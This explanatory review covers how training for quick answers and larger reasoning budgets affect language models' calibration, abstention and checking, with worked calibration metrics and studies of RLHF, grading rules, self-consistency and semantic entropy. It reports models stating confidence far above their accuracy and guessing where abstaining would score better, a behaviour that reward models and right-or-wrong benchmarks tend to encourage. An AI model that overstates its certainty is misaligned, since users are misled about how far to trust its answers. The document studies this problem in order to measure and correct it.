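# How expected response time shapes language models' confidence and checking

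## What response time, confidence and checking mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. For years, most of that further training, and most of the tests used to rank the trained models, involved one quick answer per question. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and some products generate several answers or check a draft using a search engine. Researchers therefore need to find out whether preparing a model to answer fast teaches it to assert rather than check, and whether extra time to think changes its stated confidence.

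### Tokens, samples and time

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. During decode, it produces the rest one at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token becomes input to the next step, until the software picks a special end marker. The model cannot erase earlier tokens, so if a reply begins with a wrong date, a correction has to come as more text.

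The length of the output therefore sets most of the wait. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) gives the decode time as

L = y × (d + eB + fBx)

where y is the number of output tokens, x the number of tokens in the prompt and B the number of requests the machine serves together; d, e and f are constants for a particular model and machine. With load and prompt fixed, twice as many tokens take twice as long. The prompt matters much less, because the machine processes its tokens in parallel. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) fitted a similar formula to small devices running models that take images as well as text, and there one more output token cost at least ten times as much time as one more input token.

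Sampling ten answers takes ten times the tokens of one, but a server can generate them in parallel, so the user may wait hardly any longer. Test-time compute is the computation used in running a model, as opposed to training it. Researchers mostly measure it in tokens and samples rather than seconds.

A reasoning model uses much of this budget before it answers, because its developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought, intermediate text in which it works on the problem. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of such tokens per response. A model that answers at once must compute the first token of its answer from the prompt in a single pass through the network. With a chain of thought, every token already written is input to the next pass, so the answer can depend on an intermediate result or on a second method that gave a different number.

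That room lets a model check its work before answering, by recomputing, trying an alternative, backtracking, or consulting a tool or source. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label such steps in 15,282 responses from 15 small open models. Reasoning models corrected themselves in about 21–55% of responses, and comparison models in 3–15%. Some of this visible checking was only weakly linked to correct answers. Over repeated attempts at the same mathematics problems, responses with a self-correction were right more often than those without one, by 27 percentage points in the reasoning version of one model but only 8 in its ordinary version. Expressions of doubt were not linked to higher accuracy in either version. Counting phrases like "let me check" is therefore a weak measure of useful checking. Developers of commercial models often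 hide the chain of thought altogether, so outsiders can see only tool calls and final answers.

### A model without a clock

A language model receives tokens and has no access to its own speed, as Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* The same 200 tokens of code may take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip or 20 on a consumer card, and the text doesn't show which. When Garikaparthi asked GPT-5 to estimate in advance how long its own tasks would take, the median estimate was about six times the true duration. After finishing tasks that had taken 8 seconds, GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 42.

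The length of a response can stand in for the time it took, though. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six models pairs of responses and asked which had taken longer to generate. With no hint about token counts, the models were right in 67 to 92% of cases. They also gave shorter answers to users who said they were in a hurry.

Time pressure therefore arrives indirectly. At run time it can be a hard cap on output, and OpenAI warns that its cap may cut a response off during the reasoning, before any visible answer. It can also be an "effort" setting, which Anthropic's *Effort* documentation describes as ranging from low to max and calls "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The documentation also says that Claude Haiku 5.5, on long agent prompts at low effort, is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check. The closest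 equivalent to a clock is the running countdown of tokens left for a job, described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, though the model can still exceed that budget.

In training, the pressure comes from how outputs are scored. Some developers use a length penalty, which subtracts reward for long outputs. Human raters compare finished replies, often without seeing the work behind them. Most benchmarks grade a single answer, usually giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that under this scheme, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Such grading allows no second attempt and gives no credit for admitting doubt, but it does not reward speed itself, since a model may reason for pages before giving its one graded answer.

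### Three claims and a two-by-two comparison

The hypothesis is that a model prepared for quick answers learns to assert where it could have checked. It contains three claims:

1. Training for quick answers raises confidence, relative to how often the model is right.
2. Training for quick answers reduces checking, even when the model has room to check.
3. A larger budget at run time changes the confidence a model states, with no further training.

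Any one of these could be true without the others. In the traces that Nyandwi and colleagues collected, reasoning models corrected themselves far more often than the comparison models, but on one mathematics benchmark their certainty was no better judged. GPT-4o judged that the certainty expressed matched the strength of the reasoning in 66.1% of the reasoning models' responses, against 67.9% for the comparison models. GPT-4o could see the correct answer while labelling, so these figures probably reflect correctness as well as tone.

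The claim about run-time budget leaves open whether more reasoning makes a model's confidence more or less reliable, because the evidence is mixed. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that the confidence percentages stated by a DeepSeek reasoning model barely separated right answers from wrong ones when it replied at once, but separated them much better after a few hundred tokens of reasoning. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, and found that overconfidence grew with the thinking budget.

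Training and run-time budget usually change together, which is why a plain contrast between a fast model and a slow one settles little. Separating them takes two versions of the same base model, one trained for quick answers and one for long reasoning, with each run both ways:

| | Run fast | Run slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained fast** | Short answer, as in training | Long reasoning, unlike training |
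| **Trained slow** | Short answer, unlike training | Long reasoning, as in training |

Comparisons within a column hold the run-time budget fixed, so they isolate the effect of training on confidence and checking. To isolate the effect of the budget, the model must stay fixed, as it does within a row. Many published comparisons instead run diagonally, from top left to bottom right, and mix the two effects. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts. In five of the six pairs, the models differed in training as well as in how they reasoned. The sixth compared Qwen3-32B with itself, with thinking switched on and off.

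The design needs all four cells because the two effects may not simply add together. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested whether three pairs of model variants that accept video input decline questions that can't be answered from the video. Thinking raised the rate of correct refusals by 4 to 13 percentage points in one pair and lowered it in another. In the remaining pair, a smaller reasoning budget barely changed calibration. The effect of extra time can evidently depend on how developers trained the model to reason.

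Two of the cells also test a model under conditions that were absent from its training. If a model trained on long reasoning does badly when it has to answer immediately, the cause may be the unfamiliar format rather than the lack of time. An effort setting doesn't guarantee how many tokens a model will use, so a fair comparison matches models by the tokens they used rather than by the setting the user chose.

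### Stated confidence and answer probability

"Confidence" has two meanings in this research. Stated confidence is the text a model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "fairly certain" or "90%". Answer probability is the probability that the model gives a particular answer. Suppose a model answers the same question a hundred times and writes "Canberra" in 60 replies and "Sydney" in 40. Its answer probability for Canberra is about 0.6, even if all hundred replies add "I am 95% sure". Podolak and Verma cite earlier work showing a similar mismatch, in which a model could give one answer at 100% confidence and, on a second try, a different one at 95%.

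A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured both on the same questions and found that average stated confidence was 25–60 percentage points above the token probabilities and 60–78 points above accuracy. Stated confidence also reflects more than those probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the network's internal activations just after the answer accounted for 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explained. This result shows where stated confidence comes from, but not that it is accurate.

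Answer probability also has a measurement problem, because it depends on the text that comes before the answer. For a short answer, a researcher can combine the probabilities of its tokens, usually with a geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower just because of their length. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed which kind of confidence better ranked right answers above wrong ones.

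After a chain of thought that ends "so it must be Sydney", the probability of the token "Sydney" will usually be close to 1, regardless of the answers other chains would have led to. Estimating the probability that a reasoning model gives a particular answer therefore requires sampling whole chains and counting how many end in that answer.

The meaning of a model's confidence also depends on when the model is asked for it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, separate confidence before thinking, P(correct | prompt), from confidence after answering, P(correct | prompt, reasoning, answer). Confidence before thinking should match the share of all attempts at the question that succeed, while confidence after answering applies to a single finished attempt and can rightly fall if the reasoning went badly. A study that asks its fast model for confidence before the answer and its slow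 model afterwards is therefore comparing two different quantities.

### Measuring calibration on ten answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Three measures are common. In these measures, p is the confidence in an answer and c is the outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts n answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size: ECE = Σ (|B|/n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|. Lower is better.
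- **The Brier score** is the mean of (p − c)² over all answers. Lower is better.
- **AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In an invented example, a model that replies quickly gives ten answers. It states 90% confidence in five of them, and four of those are right. It states 30% confidence in the other five, and two are right.

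The 90% bin has an accuracy of 0.8 and the 30% bin 0.4, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in each, and ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% contributes 0.01 and the wrong one 0.81, while each right answer at 30% contributes 0.49 and each wrong one 0.09. These sum to 2.10, and dividing by the 10 answers gives a score of 0.21.

AUROC compares the confidence of each of the six right answers with that of each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. A pair scores one point if the right answer has higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied. Each of the four right answers at 90% is higher than three wrong answers and tied with one, for 3.5 points. Each of the two right answers at 30% is tied with three wrong answers and lower than one, for 1.5 points. The total is 17 points out of 24, or 0.71.

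ECE alone can make a useless model look good, as Finlay and colleagues warn. If the model had stated 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would have been a perfect 0, but the stated confidence would no longer have helped anyone pick out the errors. Its AUROC would have dropped to 0.5 and its Brier score would have worsened to 0.24. AUROC, however, doesn't measure whether the stated percentages match the model's actual accuracy. Halving every percentage would leave it unchanged, since it depends only on their order.

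Suppose the same model thinks for longer about the same ten questions. Nothing changes for the five answers it gave with 90% confidence. Of the other five, three are now right instead of two, but the model's stated confidence in all five has risen from 30% to 80%.

| | Quick run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0.00 | +0.15 |
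| ECE | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.225 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The model has become more accurate and more overconfident, because its confidence rose more than its accuracy. ECE and the Brier score can fail to show this. If the slow run had stated 70% for those five answers instead of 80%, ECE would have stayed at exactly 0.10 and the Brier score at exactly 0.21, while overconfidence rose from zero to ten points. Neither measure shows whether confidence is too high or too low, so a study of overconfidence should also report mean confidence minus accuracy.

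In real networks too, accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy on new digits kept improving throughout training, but its ECE began to rise after 20 passes through the training data. Conversely, Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart on one set of factual questions, but its ECE was 0.037 lower.

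ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Weighted by size, the signed gaps of the bins add up to exactly mean confidence minus accuracy. ECE adds the same gaps with the minus signs removed, so overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another. In the quick run they cancelled completely, which is how a gap of 0 went with an ECE of 0.10. In the slow run both bins were overconfident and the two figures agree at 0.15. Wenger and colleagues prove a general version. Let o be the mean confidence on wrong answers and u the mean of 1 − p on right ones; then

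|o × P(wrong) − u × P(right)| ≤ ECE

and the left side works out to |mean confidence − accuracy|. For the quick run it is 0.45 × 0.4 − 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.

ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so a paper's averages can give a lower bound when it doesn't report ECE. With 100 to 500 reasoning tokens, the DeepSeek model that Podolak and Verma tested went from 41% to 63% accuracy and from an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.80. Its mean stated confidence was about 95% on right answers and fell to about 80% on wrong ones. If those averages belong to the same budget, mean confidence was about 0.89 against an accuracy of 0.63, so ECE was at least 0.26. The model had become much better at giving lower confidence to its wrong answers, but it was still far too confident overall.

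## Chat training and grading on a single answer

An ordinary chat assistant belongs in the top left cell of the two-by-two table because it answers at once and was trained largely on single replies. After pretraining, developers usually train such a model in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones they chose. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices, then uses those predictions to score the assistant's replies during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the compared pairs.

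This training can change the probability a model gives its answers, how confident it says it is, and whether it answers or says "I don't know". The evidence differs for each.

### Answer probability before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training on the same subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question, OpenAI recorded the probability the model gave to each of the answers A, B, C and D, grouped these probabilities into bins, and calculated how often the answers in each bin were right. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the probabilities and how often the answers were right, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

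These plots show the probability the model assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions, not the confidence it stated. Both measure the probability of a single letter, so the run-time budget is fixed and the change comes from training. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the change, because the two versions did equally well on average on the report's multiple-choice exams. OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 can be confidently wrong and fail to double-check its work, but gave no figures for checking before and after post-training.

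Kalai and colleagues explain that pretraining corrects overconfidence automatically. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the likelier one is right 70% of the time. A model that gives the likelier answer a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or about 0.76. Lowering that probability to 0.7 reduces the average loss to its minimum, about 0.61.

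A reward of one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one has no such correction. If the model gives the more likely answer, which is right in 70% of cases, with probability p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. The reward pushes the model to give that answer every time, even though it is wrong in 30% of cases. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which keeps p below 1.

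In later experiments with open models, the change appeared during preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, measuring how each spread its probability over answers with different meanings. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning, both trained with a loss like the one above, were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested models from successive stages of four open training recipes on 500 multiple-choice questions. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, mean probability minus accuracy rose by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

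Rescaling the models' probabilities corrects most of this damage. Moon applied temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number to soften all its probabilities. After that, calibration error differed between the two stages by no more than 0.015, and AUROC by no more than 0.016, so the models' confidence separated correct answers from errors about equally well at both stages. Commercial chat models show a similar pattern. On MMLU, *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of questions for GPT-4o Mini and 22.7% for GPT-4o. After recalibration, GPT-4o's ECE was no higher than 0.048 on any benchmark.

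More training can also undo the change. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning brought a small Qwen model's ECE to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.879. The training data covered the same tasks as the test, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

Differences between models can affect calibration more than post-training does. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

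### Raters, reward models and stated confidence

Raters see a model's words but not its probabilities, so preference training could change how sure a model sounds separately from those probabilities. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared successive versions of GPT-3. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions used more hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe") than expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). The RLHF version used more expressions of certainty than hedges.

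They then looked for the cause in four preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters were therefore biased against hedging rather than in favour of emphatic certainty. The differences are small, and hedged replies may also have been worse in other ways.

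Zhou and colleagues avoided that second difficulty in a test of a reward model trained with these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. A model that learns from such scores will tend to drop its hedges and just state the answer. Readers take plain answers as confident. In a trial with 25 participants, people relied on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain.

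*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how reward models respond to confidence given as a number. Leng and colleagues made two copies of each reply and added a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with the high score, even when raters had rejected the reply. The paper also compared two open models before and after preference training, asking each for its confidence from 0 to 10 after every answer. The scores were spread out before training and clustered at the top afterwards.

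This does not always worsen measured calibration. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, ECE fell in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and prompt, although the paper describes RLHF as degrading calibration. Accuracy had often risen, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, with direct answers to questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 72% to 76% and ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.17. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, mean stated confidence (accuracy plus ECE) rose from about 93% to 94%.

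Changing the reward gives more direct evidence of cause. When Leng and colleagues adjusted it to favor high confidence only on better-than-average replies, ECE on the same questions dropped to 0.05, with accuracy at 77%. The model's confidence came down to roughly the right level overall, but it still barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC unchanged at 0.58.

The chat format may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when it comes from the user. When a user asks "are you sure?", the assistant is judging an answer that appears as its own earlier output.

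### Why a single grade rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues examine whether a model answers at all, starting with pretraining. To produce only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones. They prove that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model has no way to tell valid statements from invalid ones about facts it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

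A finished assistant could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but guessing scores better on average when answers are graded only as right or wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this grading, so developers who tune their models to do well on them will tend to favour guessing.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and score accordingly: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

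p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays if this is greater than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. For a model with a 30% chance of being right:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.30 − 0.70 × 3 = −1.80 | Abstain |

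The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. With t = 0, the rule is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. With t = 0.75, the model also needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. If that chance is 30% but the model estimates 80%, it will answer and lose 1.8 points on average.

This argument about incentives does not show how much of the guessing they cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, without separating them by experiment. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports behaviour that fits the argument but does not settle the question. Five models received questions that left out what the questions referred to. The models asked for clarification in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest, and their wrong guesses were no more likely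 to contain a hedge than other wrong answers.

### Models that receive the scoring rule

If models guess only because they expect right-or-wrong grading, telling them a different grading rule should stop them. In a 2026 follow-up that Moon summarises, Kalai and colleagues tried this with four frontier models. All four abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

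Moon's own test used 12 versions of small open models. At t = 0.75, they abstained on an average of only 20% of questions, although they got just 35–61% right when forced to answer. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

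Poor self-knowledge is only part of the explanation, because models also made little use of the confidence information they had. Moon showed the models their own answer, told them the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.037. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) put the penalty in the prompt and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. Moon reports that the abstention rate barely changed as the penalty grew, but that applying a threshold to the stated confidence afterwards would have improved the scores.

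Not every model fails in these ways. A 32-billion-parameter model in Moon's study did better at t = 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining, and so did a small Qwen model after training on examples of answering or abstaining according to the threshold. The same training failed on another small model. Other researchers have tried rewarding calibrated confidence directly, and some newer benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers.

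Moon's comparison of training stages also weakens the simple explanation that preference training makes models overconfident and therefore more likely to guess. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, overconfidence in answer probability rose in all four recipes, but so did scores under the threshold rule.

### Time pressure or grading?

Right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for guessing when it is unsure, however long it has reasoned. Kalai and colleagues point out that this is true even after a failed search. Chat training has mostly combined short replies with grading on a single answer, so either could produce a habit of guessing in chat models. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the length of replies during training while keeping the grading fixed, which none of the experiments above did.

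The grading rule affects how much checking is worth. Suppose a model has an answer with an 80% chance of being right, no alternative to offer, and a perfect way to check it. Under right-or-wrong grading, the model should submit the answer even if it fails the check, so it scores 0.8 on average whether or not it checks. With a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points and abstaining scores 0, submitting the answer unchecked scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, while checking first and abstaining if the answer fails scores 0.8. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards a check only when it leads to a better answer.

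More time helps with only some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. But reasoning cannot produce a birthday that the model never learned, and Kalai and colleagues add that some questions have no findable answer. In both cases, the only remedy is to abstain, which the usual grading discourages.

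Leng and colleagues' results allow a rough test of run-time budget alongside training. Their Llama 3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems both directly and after step-by-step reasoning:

| | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Before RLHF** | Accuracy 12%, ECE 0.86 | Accuracy 55%, ECE 0.44 |
| **After RLHF** | Accuracy 11%, ECE 0.88 | Accuracy 74%, ECE 0.26 |

If all the error is overconfidence, accuracy plus ECE again gives mean stated confidence, which is between 98% and 100% in every cell. Letting the model reason made it far more accurate but barely changed its stated confidence. The quick answers were badly overconfident because nearly all of them were wrong, not because answering quickly raised the model's stated confidence. However, confidence was already so close to 100% that neither RLHF nor quick answering could have raised it much.

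*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that average confidence in hallucinated answers fell from 0.837 before reasoning to 0.758 after answering. Hallucinated answers still had the highest confidence of any response type at both points. The drop may not be due to reasoning alone, because the second measurement was taken after the model had also given its answer.

The closest thing to time pressure in these experiments is an instruction in Moon's prompts to "Keep your reply to a few words." At t = 0.75, this instruction cut average abstention from 20% to 9%. In a model that Moon had trained to abstain, it raised the share of questions answered from 1% to over 90%. The effect may not be specific to brevity, since one rewording of the scoring rule lowered abstention almost as far, to 10%. In three of the four model families, nearly all the abstentions were replies that didn't open with a refusal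 but gave no answer when read as a whole. A limit of a few words leaves little room for such a reply, so the instruction may have kept the models from expressing doubt without making them more confident.

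## Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement

Asking a model the same question many times shows how often its answer changes, which a single reply can't show. This needs no further training, only more computation at run time. Since the samples can run in parallel, a developer can measure a fast system's uncertainty without making users wait for long reasoning.

### Voting over chains of thought

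Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the best-known version to raise accuracy. Researchers then usually produced a chain of thought by greedy decoding, in which the software picks the most probable token at every step. Self-consistency replaces that one chain with a vote:

1. Prompt the model with worked examples, so that it reasons before it answers.
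2. Sample many chains, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, so that the chains differ.
3. Set the reasoning aside, count the final answers and return the most common one.

Voting over sampled chains relies on the idea that correct chains tend to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones do. One test problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. The greedy chain of PaLM, a Google model, left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a vote over 40 chains raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% without any training aimed at voting.

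The winning answer's share of the votes also serves as a confidence estimate. It approximates the probability that a sampled chain ends in that answer. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose with this share, and they proposed using low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. The probabilities of individual chains were far less informative. They were nearly equal after adjusting for length, and weighting the votes by them gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than a plain count.

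With only a few samples, the share that give a particular answer is a rough estimate of how likely the model is to give it. If that probability is 0.6, the share in ten samples has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15, so a result of 0.5 or 0.7 wouldn't be surprising.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Vote counting needs answers that match exactly, which suits numbers and multiple-choice letters. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sampling ten answers and having a language model judge, for pairs of answers, whether each implies the other in the context of the question. Answers that imply each other go into one group. Semantic entropy is then the entropy over the groups:

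SE = −Σ p ln p

where p is a group's share of the samples. This is the simpler of two versions. The other computes p from token probabilities and performed about equally well.

Suppose a model receives a question about Australia's capital ten times. Six replies amount to Canberra, three to Sydney and one to Melbourne. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

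Other splits show how this differs from the share of agreeing samples:

| Split of ten samples | Share of the largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6–4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6–3–1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| Ten different answers | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The most common answer has the same share in all three middle rows, but entropy rises as the other answers become more varied. Entropy is not a probability, so researchers mostly judge it by AUROC.

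Farquhar and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning and compute the entropy across the groups. They report that this measure tells right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task. Entropy computed without the grouping reached 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, and using the probability it gave to "true", reached 0.698. The grouping can go wrong. One model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups, so it reported uncertainty that came mostly from how precisely the model gave the date.

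### One quick answer, ten quick answers or one long chain

Podolak and Verma compared stated confidence with semantic entropy in one model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further for long reasoning. Their 270 questions came from five public datasets, and 126 were on facts, 134 on mathematics and 10 on other topics. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so the model had to produce an answer rather than recognise one.

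The researchers ran the model in three ways. In the quick condition, they closed the reasoning before it began, and the model gave an answer followed by a confidence from 0 to 100%. In the forced-reasoning condition, they set a budget of up to 3,500 tokens. If the model stopped early, they appended "Wait," to make it continue, and when the budget ran out, they cut the reasoning off and asked for the answer and confidence. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers without any reasoning and took the largest group of matching answers as the model's answer.

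| | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | | | |
| One quick answer, stated confidence | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| About 200 tokens of reasoning, stated confidence | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten quick answers, semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| One quick answer, stated confidence | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| About 200 tokens of reasoning, stated confidence | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
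| Ten quick answers, semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Over all 270 questions, the three AUROCs were 0.56, 0.72 and 0.88. With more reasoning, stated confidence came close to semantic entropy, but this took about 200 tokens for factual questions and 3,500 for mathematics.

The fact questions give a cleaner comparison because reasoning hardly changed how many the model got right. Its stated confidence still became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, accuracy doubled, so the two measures were ranking different sets of answers, with different mistakes.

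DeepSeek-R1-32B produced the ten answers used to compute semantic entropy without reasoning, just as it produced the single quick answer. The spread of those ten answers separated right from wrong far better than the confidence the model stated with one reply. The uncertainty was already in the model's output distribution, but a single quick reply did not show it. The model stayed the same throughout, so this is an effect of run-time budget, though the unfamiliar format of answering without reasoning may explain some of the quick condition's poor results, as it may when a user switches thinking off.

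Podolak and Verma then asked where the better confidence came from. The network might hold an internal estimate of its own certainty and output it, or it might have no reliable estimate until it has written out some alternatives, in which case its stated percentage summarizes the chain of thought. To test this, they gave DeepSeek's chain of thought alone to a separate reader model, which had to predict the final answer and how likely it was. For instance, a chain about Charles Babbage's birthplace that switches between Cambridge and London gives any reader reason to doubt the answer. In the May 2025 preprint, the reader model's confidence closely resembled DeepSeek's and was about as reliable. The abstract of the published version, from November 2025, keeps the main finding but doesn't mention the reader model.

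The preprint's results don't establish its conclusion that the model has no internal uncertainty signal to draw on. The reader test shows that the chain is enough to reconstruct the stated confidence, but the network could still contain a further signal that isn't reflected in the stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found such a signal in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance. The entropy of its token probabilities, from a single pass, reached 0.701, and classifiers applied to its internal activations reached up to 0.837. In Gemma, the information was therefore present before any sampling or long reasoning, though DeepSeek-R1-32B could differ.

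### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it consistently. If all ten replies name Sydney as Australia's capital, the share is 1 and the entropy is 0, but the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore intend their method only for "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they note that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

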